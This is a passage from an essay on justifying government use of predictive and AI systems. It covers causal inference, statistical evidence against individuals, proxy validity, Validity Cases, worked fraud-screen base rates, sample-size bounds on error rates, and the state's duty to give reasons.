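Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 to describe language models, which string words together by probability without reference to what they mean. Bender's article doesn't support using the phrase to criticize AI in general, as people now do. In it, she argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that programs for predicting the shape of proteins, playing chess, matching photographs and producing text are separate systems. The argument about form concerns only the programs that produce text. It doesn't apply to a risk score fitted to wages and addresses, which may be bad for many other reasons but contains no sentences for a reader to over-interpret.

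Even for text, Bender's question is about how it is used. In slides for a medical lecture, Bender asks when, if ever, synthetic text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable", and then sets out criteria for judging particular uses in medicine.

Of the 2026 article's criticisms of the idea of AI, the most relevant to government is that it lets people hand over decisions they ought to answer for. One example is Diella, a chatbot that Albania's government had set up to help citizens use public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, with the aim of preventing corruption. Bender argues that if awarding a tender is a fully mechanical process, the government can automate it. If it takes judgement, which she thinks far more likely, then elected officials are shirking their duty to exercise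 that judgement. In her view, they have replaced it at best with a lottery, and more probably with a system that repeats past biases.

She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of how software makes it hard for a claimant to find the people responsible, even though they still exist. Many people build, buy and run a system, so each can blame another. Software makers use licences to deny liability. People also accept bugs as normal and find it easy to blame the computer.

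This complaint about responsibility can apply even to a very accurate model, so a good record doesn't answer it. It would lose its force at an agency where a named official answers for each output, has the time and power to change it, and can be seen to do so. The complaint is also about institutions, since an agency can hide responsibility just as well behind a rule-based program or an outside contractor.

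### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a different point, which applies to risk scores as much as to text. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he distinguishes what we learn by watching from what we would learn by acting. The probability that people find work given that they had coaching is P(work | coaching), while the probability that they would find work if the office coached them is P(work | do(coaching)). Ordinary machine learning estimates the first, which can be a very bad guide to the second.

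Take a job centre whose advisers send most of their harder cases to a coach. The numbers are invented.

| | Coached | Of whom found work | Not coached | Of whom found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Easier cases | 100 | 80 (80%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 170 (42.5%) | 600 | 370 (62%) |

Coached people found work less often than the others, 42.5% against 62%. A model without data on how hard each case was would correctly treat coaching as a bad sign. Yet coaching raised the chance of work by ten percentage points in both groups. To find its effect, an analyst can take the success rate within each group and weight it by that group's share of all claimants, where z stands for how hard the case is:

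P(work | do(coaching)) = Σ_z P(work | coaching, z) P(z)

Coaching raises the rate from 20% to 30% among harder cases, who are 40% of claimants, and from 70% to 80% among easier cases, who are the other 60%. The overall rate would be 60% if everyone were coached (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) and 50% if nobody were (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7). An official who treated the model's prediction as advice would cancel the programme even though it works.

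The calculation is right only if difficulty is the one thing that affects both who gets a coach and who finds work. The table can't show whether this is true. To find out, someone has to know how the advisers choose who gets a coach, or run a trial that assigns coaching at random. Questions about one person, such as whether a particular claimant would have found work with a coach, are even harder to answer, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without one.

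The claim implies that a score can be good enough for one government purpose and worthless for another. The job centre could use its model to forecast next year's caseload, provided it keeps coaching the same sort of people, but not to decide whom to coach. Many public decisions are of the second kind. Recht points out that even Meehl's questions were about the results of actions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released or whether a depressed patient will commit suicide if a hospital doesn't admit them. Past rates can answer these questions only to the extent that officials have taken the same action with similar people. Recht also cites a complaint by Wang and colleagues that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem doesn't help to discover better interventions.

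An agency could look for evidence against this objection by acting on the system's advice in a randomly chosen half of its cases and comparing the results. It could also fit a model to data from a randomised trial, so that the model finds patterns in the effects of actions. Pearl's point is about where data come from and what people assume about them. It gives officials no special advantage, because a caseworker who has watched a hundred coached clients fail to find work can easily draw the same wrong conclusion.

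### The group and the person

In 1942 Gordon Allport objected to applying group rates to individuals, in a passage that Meehl quoted. Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport thought it a fatal mistake to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He argued that the delinquent will either reoffend or not, and that anyone who knew all the causes at work in his life could predict which. The delinquent's chances depend on "the pattern of his life", Allport wrote, not on frequencies in the population.

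Allport was right that the 80% is not a property of the young man, who also belongs to other groups. If he has a steady job, and 30% of delinquents with steady jobs reoffend, then the rates for his two groups are very different, and neither is his own. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A model with more data places him in a narrower group, but someone still chose which facts to record. The figure reflects what the agency knows, and the agency has to act before it knows all the causes.

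In 1952, Bradford Hill called this kind of objection the most frequent and the most foolish criticism of statistics in medicine. He replied that clinicians also generalise, choosing a method because of what they have seen before, "whether it be in only two or three cases or in a score". A fraud officer who has a feeling about a claim is generalising too, usually from fewer cases than a model uses and without any record of them.

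Hill's reply refutes the claim that group data can't inform a prediction about a person. If Allport were right that knowing a person's life allows better predictions than a statistical table does, professionals who study each case closely should predict better than formulas, but Meehl found the opposite. Another version of the objection is that even an excellent prediction may be the wrong kind of reason to act against someone.

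The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out this version in the 1970s with a puzzle about gatecrashers. A thousand people watch a rodeo. The organiser knows that 499 paid and 501 climbed in without paying, but there were no tickets and nobody can say who paid. The organiser picks one spectator and sues for the entrance fee. A civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, so the organiser should apparently win. The same argument works against every other spectator, so the organiser could collect a thousand fees even though 499 people had already paid.

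The problem remains even if 980 of the 1,000 spectators climbed in. The probability that a given spectator did so is then 98%, but most people still feel that a court shouldn't find against someone just for being there. Yet they would accept a witness who reports seeing the spectator climb the fence, even if such witnesses are right only 90% of the time. The court would then be preferring the evidence that is more likely to lead to a wrong verdict.

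David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an answer in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call a belief sensitive if its holder would probably not have held it had it been false. If this spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing a climber. But the share of gatecrashers in the crowd would have been practically the same, so the court would still have found against the spectator.

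Philosophers often connect sensitivity with knowledge. But Enoch, Spectre and Fisher don't think a court should accept more wrong verdicts merely so that its right ones count as knowledge. They argue that courts have a practical reason to care about sensitivity, because insensitive evidence destroys the incentive to obey the law. Suppose a ticket costs £10 and the penalty for climbing in without one is £50. If the court relies on statistics about the crowd, every spectator owes £50 whether or not they paid, so buying a ticket doesn't reduce the penalty. Now suppose that witnesses identify 90% of climbers and wrongly accuse 10% of those who paid. The expected penalty is then £45 for climbing in and £5 for paying, so a £10 ticket reduces the expected penalty by £40.

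A benefits agency can distinguish patterns that depend on what a claimant did from those that depend only on the claimant's group. Suppose it stops payments to people because 80% of past claimants of the same age, postcode and family type had errors in their claims. A claimant who reports all their income still loses the money. If the system instead flags a claim because the employer's wage records don't match the claimant's, accurate reporting would usually prevent the flag. A model might learn either kind of pattern. An official who suspects people from a certain estate is also relying on a group pattern, even without a computer.

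Testers can check whether a system relies on group characteristics or on facts about conduct. They can take real records, keep the group characteristics fixed, change the facts about conduct, and see whether the score changes. If it changes a lot, the gatecrasher objection has little force against that system. The objection is also weaker when a flag only leads an official to open the file, because the official can then look for evidence about the claimant. It applies fully if the agency stops payments before investigating.

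### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives the most ambitious version of the pattern view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", which includes calculation, classification and prediction. He does not mean the word as an insult, and machines may do all of these far better than people. He reserves "judgement" for deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right, takes responsibility for acting well in it, and treats the situation as more than their description of it.

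Much of the argument concerns that last condition. Every description divides up the world and leaves things out. A benefits form has a box for household size, and a woman whose grandson sleeps at her flat four nights a week has to put a number in it. A program works from that number, whereas an official with judgement can see that the box doesn't suit the family, go back to the purpose of the rule, and take responsibility for the answer. Smith thinks this requires caring whether one's description is true of something outside it. He builds on the philosopher John Haugeland, who thought the trouble with computers was that they "don't give a damn".

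Smith leaves open the possibility that an artificial system could one day have judgement. He thinks that modern machine learning handles the untidiness of the world better than older programs built from explicit rules, and that societies should use it. He worries that people will give reckoning systems tasks that need judgement, and that they will get used to reckoning and expect no more from one another. In a 1976 passage that Bender quotes, Weizenbaum similarly concluded that since nobody can make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

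On this view, a government can use a system to add up income, find missing documents and estimate risks, but a person should decide whether a family counts as one household or whether a parent's explanation is believable. That person should also be free to reject the categories on the form. An agency therefore can't justify automating a decision merely by showing that the system usually gives the same answer as its staff, because staff are responsible for their answers in a way that the system isn't.

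It is hard to say what would refute Smith, because accuracy tests don't measure commitment, but some of its effects can be observed. Testers could give a system cases in which the record is coherent but wrong, or in which the categories don't fit, and see whether it stops, asks for the missing fact and keeps to a correct answer when the user pushes for a convenient one. Smith's distinction would matter much less in practice if a system did this as dependably as good officials in situations its developers hadn't prepared it for. Officials should take the same test, because one with a target of forty files a day may also be reckoning, and Smith's argument would then be a criticism of the office as well as the machine.

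### Bureaucracies work from patterns too

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social scientists and statisticians, accept much of the pattern view's description but draw a different conclusion. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they describe large models as statistical summaries of what people have written, with no conception of truth or falsity. But they compare these models to markets and state bureaucracies, which also depend on summaries that leave most things out. A price compresses the circumstances of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number, and a category such as "single parent" reduces many different families to one label. People rely on prices every day without thinking that a price understands the economy.

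*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the comparison, defining a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. A language model connects its user with the people who wrote the text it was trained on, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. On this account, an official who asks for a draft refusal letter is borrowing from thousands of earlier letter-writers without knowing who they were or what rules they applied.

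This weakens the objection that a machine learning system has no judgement, because forms, points systems and income thresholds have none either, and governments couldn't work without them. It also suggests where problems will arise, because summaries do harm through what they omit. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market while the instabilities behind the 2008 financial crisis built up. They expect large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. An agency can check this by measuring error rates separately for ordinary and unusual cases. Equal rates would count against the account. If the account is right, an asylum office should expect its worst summaries to concern applicants from small or little-documented groups,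 and a good average could hide them.

Earlier social technologies became tolerable partly because people built other institutions around them, such as editors and libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that these protections took long, deliberate effort, which is a reason not to assume that similar ones will appear around language models by themselves.

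Farrell and Shalizi also object to a picture of government in which officials exist to carry out the leader's programme and an intelligent enough machine could do it with less resistance. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (Farrell, 2026) argues that this picture helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal bureaucracy, which used language models for open-ended tasks, "often very badly". The article acknowledges that the cuts had many other causes. Farrell contrasts the project with reformers who want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public and to report when a measure or a goal is wrong. Some of the same technology could serve either side. For example, a model that summarises benefit claims might help a minister do without caseworkers or give caseworkers time to ring claimants.

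## The view that each use needs its own validation

People who hold that each use needs its own validation say that an agency is justified in relying on a system only for the exact conclusion the evidence supports. A summary of a benefit claim may be good enough for a caseworker who is about to phone the claimant, who can correct it, but not for one who will refuse the claim without opening the file. Supporters of this view agree that a measured record matters, but they want to know what the testers measured, on whom, and whether the agency's action goes further than the measurement.

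The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that testers should validate a proposed interpretation and use of the scores, rather than the test itself. A maths test that works well for placing pupils in classes might still be a poor way to judge their teachers. Kane says testers should write down every inference and assumption that leads from the test answers to the decision, and check whether each is plausible.

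The non-profit Partnership on AI applies the same rule to courts in its guidance, *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools*. A tool might predict arrests well among defendants awaiting trial but badly among people already convicted, or work in one jurisdiction but fail in another. A court that wants to predict both missed court dates and violent crime also needs evidence that the tool predicts each one.

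### Construct, internal and external validity

Validity is how well evidence supports the way people interpret and use a system's output. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes three forms in its guidance on AI risks. The table applies them to a score that a court uses to predict whether people will commit crimes while on bail.

| Form | Question | How the score could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the system measure the concept it claims to measure? | It predicts arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant |
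| Internal validity | Could something else in the data explain the relationship? | Clerks fill in one of the input fields only after a new arrest, so the inputs contain the answer |
| External validity | Do the results hold outside the conditions of the test? | The developers tested it in a large city and a rural county bought it |

Construct validity matters most when an agency claims that a score measures more than its data support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes criteria, which people can observe directly, from constructs, which they can't. The share of textbook algebra questions that a language model answers correctly is a criterion, while "mathematical reasoning" is a construct. In a bail court, whether a defendant missed a hearing is a criterion, while dangerousness is a construct. Anyone who makes a claim about a construct has to explain why what they measured is evidence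 of it.

Internal validity doesn't require every input to cause the outcome. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that symptoms help doctors diagnose a disease even though they are effects of it. The danger is a shortcut that happens to work in one dataset. They cite a study of models that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and they could use clues about which hospital had taken the image. Testing on held-back images doesn't necessarily expose this, because a random split leaves the same clues in both parts of the data.

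### When a proxy misleads

Crime is hard to observe, so developers of risk scores usually predict arrest instead. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined how well arrest stands in for violent crime. The researchers used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, and counted how often the police made an arrest.

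The share of crimes that led to an arrest depended heavily on the type of crime. Across states, it averaged 73% for murder, 35% for robbery and 29% for rape. It also varied within states. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville.

Overall, police arrested 56% of White offenders and 42% of Black offenders. Many critics of risk scores would expect the reverse, but geography explains much of the gap. Arrest rates for the two races were similar within Memphis and within Nashville, but about half of Tennessee's recorded assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, where arrests were rare. Other research has found that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Arrest data may therefore be biased in different directions for different crimes.

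Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault in the next year. At these arrest rates, the man in Memphis has about a 10% chance of arrest and the man in Nashville about 22%. A model that predicted arrest perfectly would rate the second man about twice as risky as the first, and it would pass a test against arrest records. Fogliato and colleagues warn that scores based on arrests may badly underestimate the risk from some groups, such as sex offenders. Their data include only crimes that the police knew about, and differences in how forces report may account for some of the variation, but the data are still good evidence that a court should call such a score a prediction of arrest.

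The best-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied a commercial system that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients with complex health needs for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The system predicted each patient's costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

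The system predicted costs well for both races. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. The system therefore scored people who had received less care as if they needed less. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

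The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to notice the difference. The original system was biased even though it left out race. Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients with lower scores, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that these decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

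This finding supports choosing labels carefully, not abandoning prediction in general. Some labels closely match what the system is meant to detect. One kind of diabetic eye disease is visible in photographs of the retina, and several specialists can grade each image, so it is clear what the labels mean. When a label is a less direct proxy, researchers can check the predictions against an independent outcome that should correlate with it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare screening tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Removal partly reflects the authorities' own habits, so researchers checked hospital records and found that children with high scores were also more likely to need treatment for injuries.

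### Questions to ask before building

An agency would ideally discover a bad proxy before it paid for a system. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose three minimum criteria for justified use:

- **Validity:** the system closely reflects the concept that its designer intends to measure.
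- **Value alignment:** its goals and behaviour comply with the collective values of the people it affects and the staff who work with it, such as fairness and privacy.
- **Reliability:** its output stays consistent when different people use it, on different occasions and under different conditions.

The first criterion is whether the agency can turn the decision, or part of it, into a prediction, using data that contain both a measure of the outcome and relevant facts about each case. If it can, the second is whether the resulting model fits the values of those concerned. The third is whether the agency understands what will happen over time, as the population changes and people react to the system.

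The label should be validated before the model is tested for fairness, because any fault in the label carries over into the fairness test. A model that predicts arrest with equal error rates for two groups may still have unequal error rates in predicting who commits crimes. Consistent results don't establish validity either, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading every day.

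Coston and colleagues turn validity into a set of questions and illustrate them with a child protection hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The agency first describes the decision and what would count as getting it right. It then imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future. The staff would presumably ask whether the child in a report will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

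Next, the agency compares that question with the outcomes in its records. One candidate is whether somebody reports the family again within six months. The agency knows this for every family, but people report poor families and families of colour more often, regardless of risk. Another candidate is whether the authorities remove the child within two years, but the agency observes this only for families it investigates, which is the selective labels problem again.

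The decision can also change the outcome. Suppose an investigation leads to help for a struggling family, and the child comes to no harm. A model trained on such cases may score similar families as low risk, and an agency that relied on those scores would stop investigating the families that investigations help.

The agency also has to explain why each input should matter. For example, a previous finding of neglect plausibly raises the risk, and regular care by a grandmother plausibly lowers it. The agency must then compare the families in the data with those it will meet. In the hotline example, the data run from 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 the state began to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspicions, so later calls will include some that nobody would have made before. Finally, the agency weighs these problems against the benefits it expects, such as finding warning signs in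 long records that hotline staff have no time to read.

Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a checklist, because a checklist tends to imply that the agency will deploy the system once it has ticked every box. Their answers for the hotline are hypothetical, though, and they present the questions as a sketch. An agency that had already signed a contract for a system could presumably write plausible answers to every question.

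### Why accuracy cannot show what a score means

Mukundan and colleagues give a more formal reason for separating a score's accuracy from its meaning. In their example, an employer's model predicts which applicants will leave within a year. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer rejects those applicants automatically. Accurate predictions would support a claim about how long people stay, but they wouldn't show that the applicants lack diligence, since people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers. They also wouldn't show that rejecting these applicants improves recruitment.

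The difficulty is that different hidden explanations can produce identical records. Let O stand for everything the institution observes, including outcomes, and Z for something it can't observe, such as a motive. Any account of how the two go together has the form:

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how often each pattern of records occurs, and q(z | o) is how often, according to the account, each hidden state lies behind that pattern. For any pattern, the q's add up to 1, so summing the right-hand side over all the hidden states gives p(o) for every account. The institution therefore can't use the records to choose between accounts unless it has some further reason to restrict q.

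Suppose a benefits office finds 1,000 overpayments. Perhaps 900 claimants made honest mistakes and 100 lied, or perhaps 300 made honest mistakes and 700 lied. If the records contain nothing about intent, they are consistent with both possibilities. A model that predicted every overpayment correctly wouldn't show which is true, and neither would a million more records of the same kind. Publishing the model's code wouldn't help either, because the code shows how the model computes its predictions and contains no evidence about why people were overpaid.

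The office could gather new kinds of evidence, for example by investigating a random sample of overpayments for signs that claimants knew the rules. Until it has that evidence, Mukundan and colleagues would have it ask whether its proposed action is justified under every explanation that is still credible. Asking claimants to correct their details is reasonable whether they lied or made a mistake, but a fraud penalty is reasonable only if they lied.

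A related problem arises when the data leave out something that affects the outcome. Suppose a state university wants to predict students' marks, Y, from an admissions test, X₁, and that the quality of their schools, X₂, matters too:

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

The β's say how much the expected mark changes with each factor when the other stays the same, and ε is everything else, which averages zero at every combination of X₁ and X₂. If the university has no data on schools and fits a line using the test alone, the slope b₁ that it gets, given plenty of data, satisfies:

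b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

The error in the slope is the effect of the omitted factor multiplied by how much that factor tends to rise with each extra point on the test. Suppose a test point is worth 0.4 marks, a point of school quality is worth 0.5, and school quality rises by 0.6 on average with each test point. The fitted slope is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and nearly half of the test's apparent value comes from schooling.

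The 0.7 is the right figure for forecasting marks if the university knows only the test score, but it doesn't measure what the test itself contributes. A low score is also weak evidence that an applicant from a poor school has little capacity to learn. Adding more variables doesn't always solve the problem, because controlling for a variable that two others both influence can create a false association between those two. Someone who knows about schools has to judge which variables are missing.

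### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to set out this reasoning in a document they call a Validity Case. In it, the institution states the claim that will support a decision, says what the data and labels mean, and considers what else could explain the pattern. It explains why the evidence applies to the people concerned and specifies which uses the evidence permits. The institution also names who must answer a challenge, who can suspend the system, and which changes require a new validation.

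An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each of which has consequences. The examples from a benefits office are illustrations.

| Finding | What must follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | A score for "honesty" |
| The claim makes sense but lacks evidence | Get the evidence, narrow the use or hold back | A fraud score that the office has tested only on overpayments |
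| Evidence supports a limited use | Permit that use only, and monitor it | Choosing which claims staff check |
| Evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend reliance, investigate and reconsider past decisions | A rule change has made the flags useless |

The last row is unusual because most proposals for testing stop when the system goes live. If the fault is systematic, the agency should reopen similar cases, including those of people who never complained. It may also have to correct records derived from the score and notify other bodies that received them. The developer supplies evidence of the system's general capabilities, but the agency has to show that it works locally. The limits on use must appear in the screens and procedures that staff use, because few staff will read the technical documentation. NIST similarly recommends logging attempts to use a system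 outside its valid range.

The approach also suits language models. A hospital trial might show that automatic summaries save doctors time, but the claim that they keep the meaning needs its own evidence, and it is false if one of them turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". In one study that Mukundan and colleagues cite, GPT-4, now an old model, summarized 100 emergency visits. Of those summaries, 42% contained invented material and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. Those rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show why testers should measure omissions as well as time saved.

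Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions, and they warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. They set no universal threshold for accuracy, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough. The proposal's practical value depends on how well it distinguishes between uses of a single system.

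### A fraud screen worked through

Suppose an agency has 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is:

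P(fraud | flag) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 25%

The evidence supports the conclusion that flagged claims are about twelve times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim, which is a good reason to look at them more closely. If staff picked 6,500 claims at random, they would expect to find 130 frauds, or one in 50. Among the 6,500 flagged claims, they would find 1,600, or about one in four. The closer look still burdens 4,900 honest people, so it should start with something light, such as comparing wage records, while payments continue.

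The same evidence doesn't justify stopping payments. That would take income from 4,900 honest claimants, three for every fraud it interrupted. It would be worthwhile only if cutting off an honest person were less than a third as bad as paying a dishonest one. That is very hard to defend, because many honest claimants have no savings and couldn't pay their rent without the payments.

If the agency wanted 95% of its flags to be right while catching the same 1,600 frauds, it could flag at most 84 honest claims. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.09%, or about one honest claim in 1,170, which would take more than a modest improvement to the model.

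Further evidence about each claimant might raise the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. Suppose a check of bank records also catches 80% of frauds and wrongly implicates 5% of honest claimants, and that its mistakes are independent of the model's. Of the 6,500 flagged claims, 1,525 would fail the check, and 1,280 of those (84%) would be fraudulent. A third independent check with the same error rates would raise the share to about 99%, but the agency would then miss nearly half the fraud. Independent checks are hard to find. If the model already uses the bank records, checking them again mostly repeats its mistakes.

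These figures depend on what the agency counted. If the "fraudulent" claims in its tests were overpayments, 25% is the chance of an overpayment, and the chance of fraud could be much lower. The agency can know that the system misses 400 frauds only if it investigated a random sample of the claims the system didn't flag. If the system had the same error rates on another benefit, where only 0.5% of claims were fraudulent, staff would have to open about 13 files to find one fraud, and the agency might reasonably decide that even the closer look wasn't worth it.

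### How many test cases a claim needs

An agency may report that its system made no errors in testing. This means little unless it also gives the number of cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. If the rate were any higher, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no errors in n cases. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

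The limit that a clean test sets for the whole population can hide a much weaker one for a small group, such as one that makes up 5% of the test cases.

| Test cases, no errors | Limit on the overall error rate | Cases from the group | Limit on the group's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 250 | 1.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With 1,000 cases, the agency has good evidence that the system makes fewer than three errors per 1,000 overall. But it can't rule out an error rate of one in 20 for the group, because a system with that rate would still get all 50 of the group's cases right about 8% of the time. To have equally strong evidence for the group, the agency would need to test either 20,000 cases drawn at random or 1,000 cases drawn only from the group, which would cost much less.

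The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the agency wants to do. To show that flagged claims are worth a closer look, staff could investigate 400 of them. If 100 turned out to be fraudulent, the true share would probably lie between about 21% and 29%, which is precise enough for that purpose. To justify stopping payments on a flag alone, the agency would need to show that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.09% of honest claims. That takes about 3,500 honest claims in a row without a wrong flag. Showing the same for the group takes 70,000 randomly drawn honest claims. If the system wrongly flags one of the n honest claims tested, the upper limit on its error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the agency needs about 5,500 claims instead of 3,500.

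The arithmetic assumes that somebody knows the right answer in every test case and that the test cases resemble those the system will be used on. It also doesn't determine what error rate is acceptable. PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, said of forensic science that the size of a study limits the conclusions it can support and that the acceptable level of error depends on the context.

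### The objection that nobody tests officials this way

Agencies rarely ask an experienced fraud officer to review 3,500 honest claims without a mistake. If they refuse to use a model until it passes that test, they may keep relying on people who would do worse than the model, as professionals often did in the studies Meehl collected.

Courts have demanded little testing of human experts in forensic science. Judicature's *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* explains that scientific tests don't provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted. In 2016, PCAST could find only one properly designed study of whether examiners can match bullets and cartridges to a gun. The error rate was about 1 in 66, and could have been as high as 1 in 46, according to a passage that Forensic Resources quotes.

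Fingerprints have a better reputation, but the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* reports that the council put the false match rate at possibly 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. In 2004 the FBI held an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, as a suspect in the Madrid train bombings because of a partial fingerprint. It later cleared him, apologised and paid him compensation.

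These cases are a good argument for testing human decision-makers more. Mukundan and colleagues agree that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, and note that an agency that replaces a score with interviews must then validate the interviews. Where an agency must decide anyway, as with bail, and the system clearly does better than the officials on cases like those it will meet, the system's failure to meet some absolute standard is a poor reason to prefer the officials.

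The objection is weaker when a system makes a new kind of action possible. If the agency's officers have time to investigate 2,000 claims a year, they can't wrongly stop 4,900 honest people's payments, however bad their judgement is, but a system that scores all 100,000 claims can. Without automatic stopping, the agency would keep paying most claimants, so showing that the system is more accurate than a fraud officer doesn't settle whether to use it.

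Scale is another reason to be stricter with software. If an officer wrongly believes that a change of address suggests fraud, the mistake affects one caseload and colleagues may disagree, whereas a model with the same fault applies it to every claim in the country. On the other hand, an agency can run a model on 20,000 old cases in an afternoon, which it could never ask of its staff. Establishing the right answers is the expensive part, but once the agency has paid for that, it can also test its officers on a sample of the same cases.

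## The view that the state owes reasons, however accurate the system

Suppose thorough testing has shown that an agency's system is right about 99 claims in 100. The agency stops a woman's housing payments on the system's recommendation, and she asks why. The agency can truthfully tell her that the system is rarely wrong. People who hold that the state owes reasons say this doesn't answer her question, because she asked what justified the decision in her case and the agency told her how accurate the system had been in other people's cases.

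Emily Berman, a law professor, starts from the same point in *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* (2018). She supposes that a model is right in 99% of policing and national security decisions, and asks whether a government that acts on it is still governing by law. A better label or a larger test can't settle that question, because she has already supposed that the testing went well.

### Power that people can check

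The fullest argument for the view is Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). Lazar, a philosopher, treats power as one-way control, in which some people can shape the options and prospects of others who can't do the same to them. Such power threatens people's freedom and their standing as equals even when the powerful mean well. Anyone who governs therefore has to justify what they use their power for and how they use it, and show who gave them the right to use it. An accurate system may achieve good ends, but its accuracy doesn't justify how the government decides or show who gave it the authority to do so.

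Lazar imagines a town whose computer picks 100 residents at random to enforce the litter laws, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The computer did choose that resident, but nobody can tell, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the chosen residents any authority. The example illustrates what he calls the publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so properly and with authority.

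On this account, the government owes its explanations mainly to the whole political community, because the community authorised it. It needn't explain every decision unprompted, but it must be able to explain any of them. If an official reaches the right answer by an unauthorised method, the rest of the community has grounds to complain, even if the claimant may not.

Lazar thinks an agency has to show which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, whether like cases got like results, and which people made the choices that shaped it, but not the arithmetic inside a neural network. This kind of account showed that Australia's Robodebt scheme used an income-averaging rule that it should not have applied. The agency also has to show that its results are robust. Two models that are each right about 90% of claims can disagree about as many as 20% of them, if they make their mistakes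 on different people. If a developer picked one of the two for no particular reason, some claimants lost money because of an arbitrary choice, which can't be detected from the accuracy figure.

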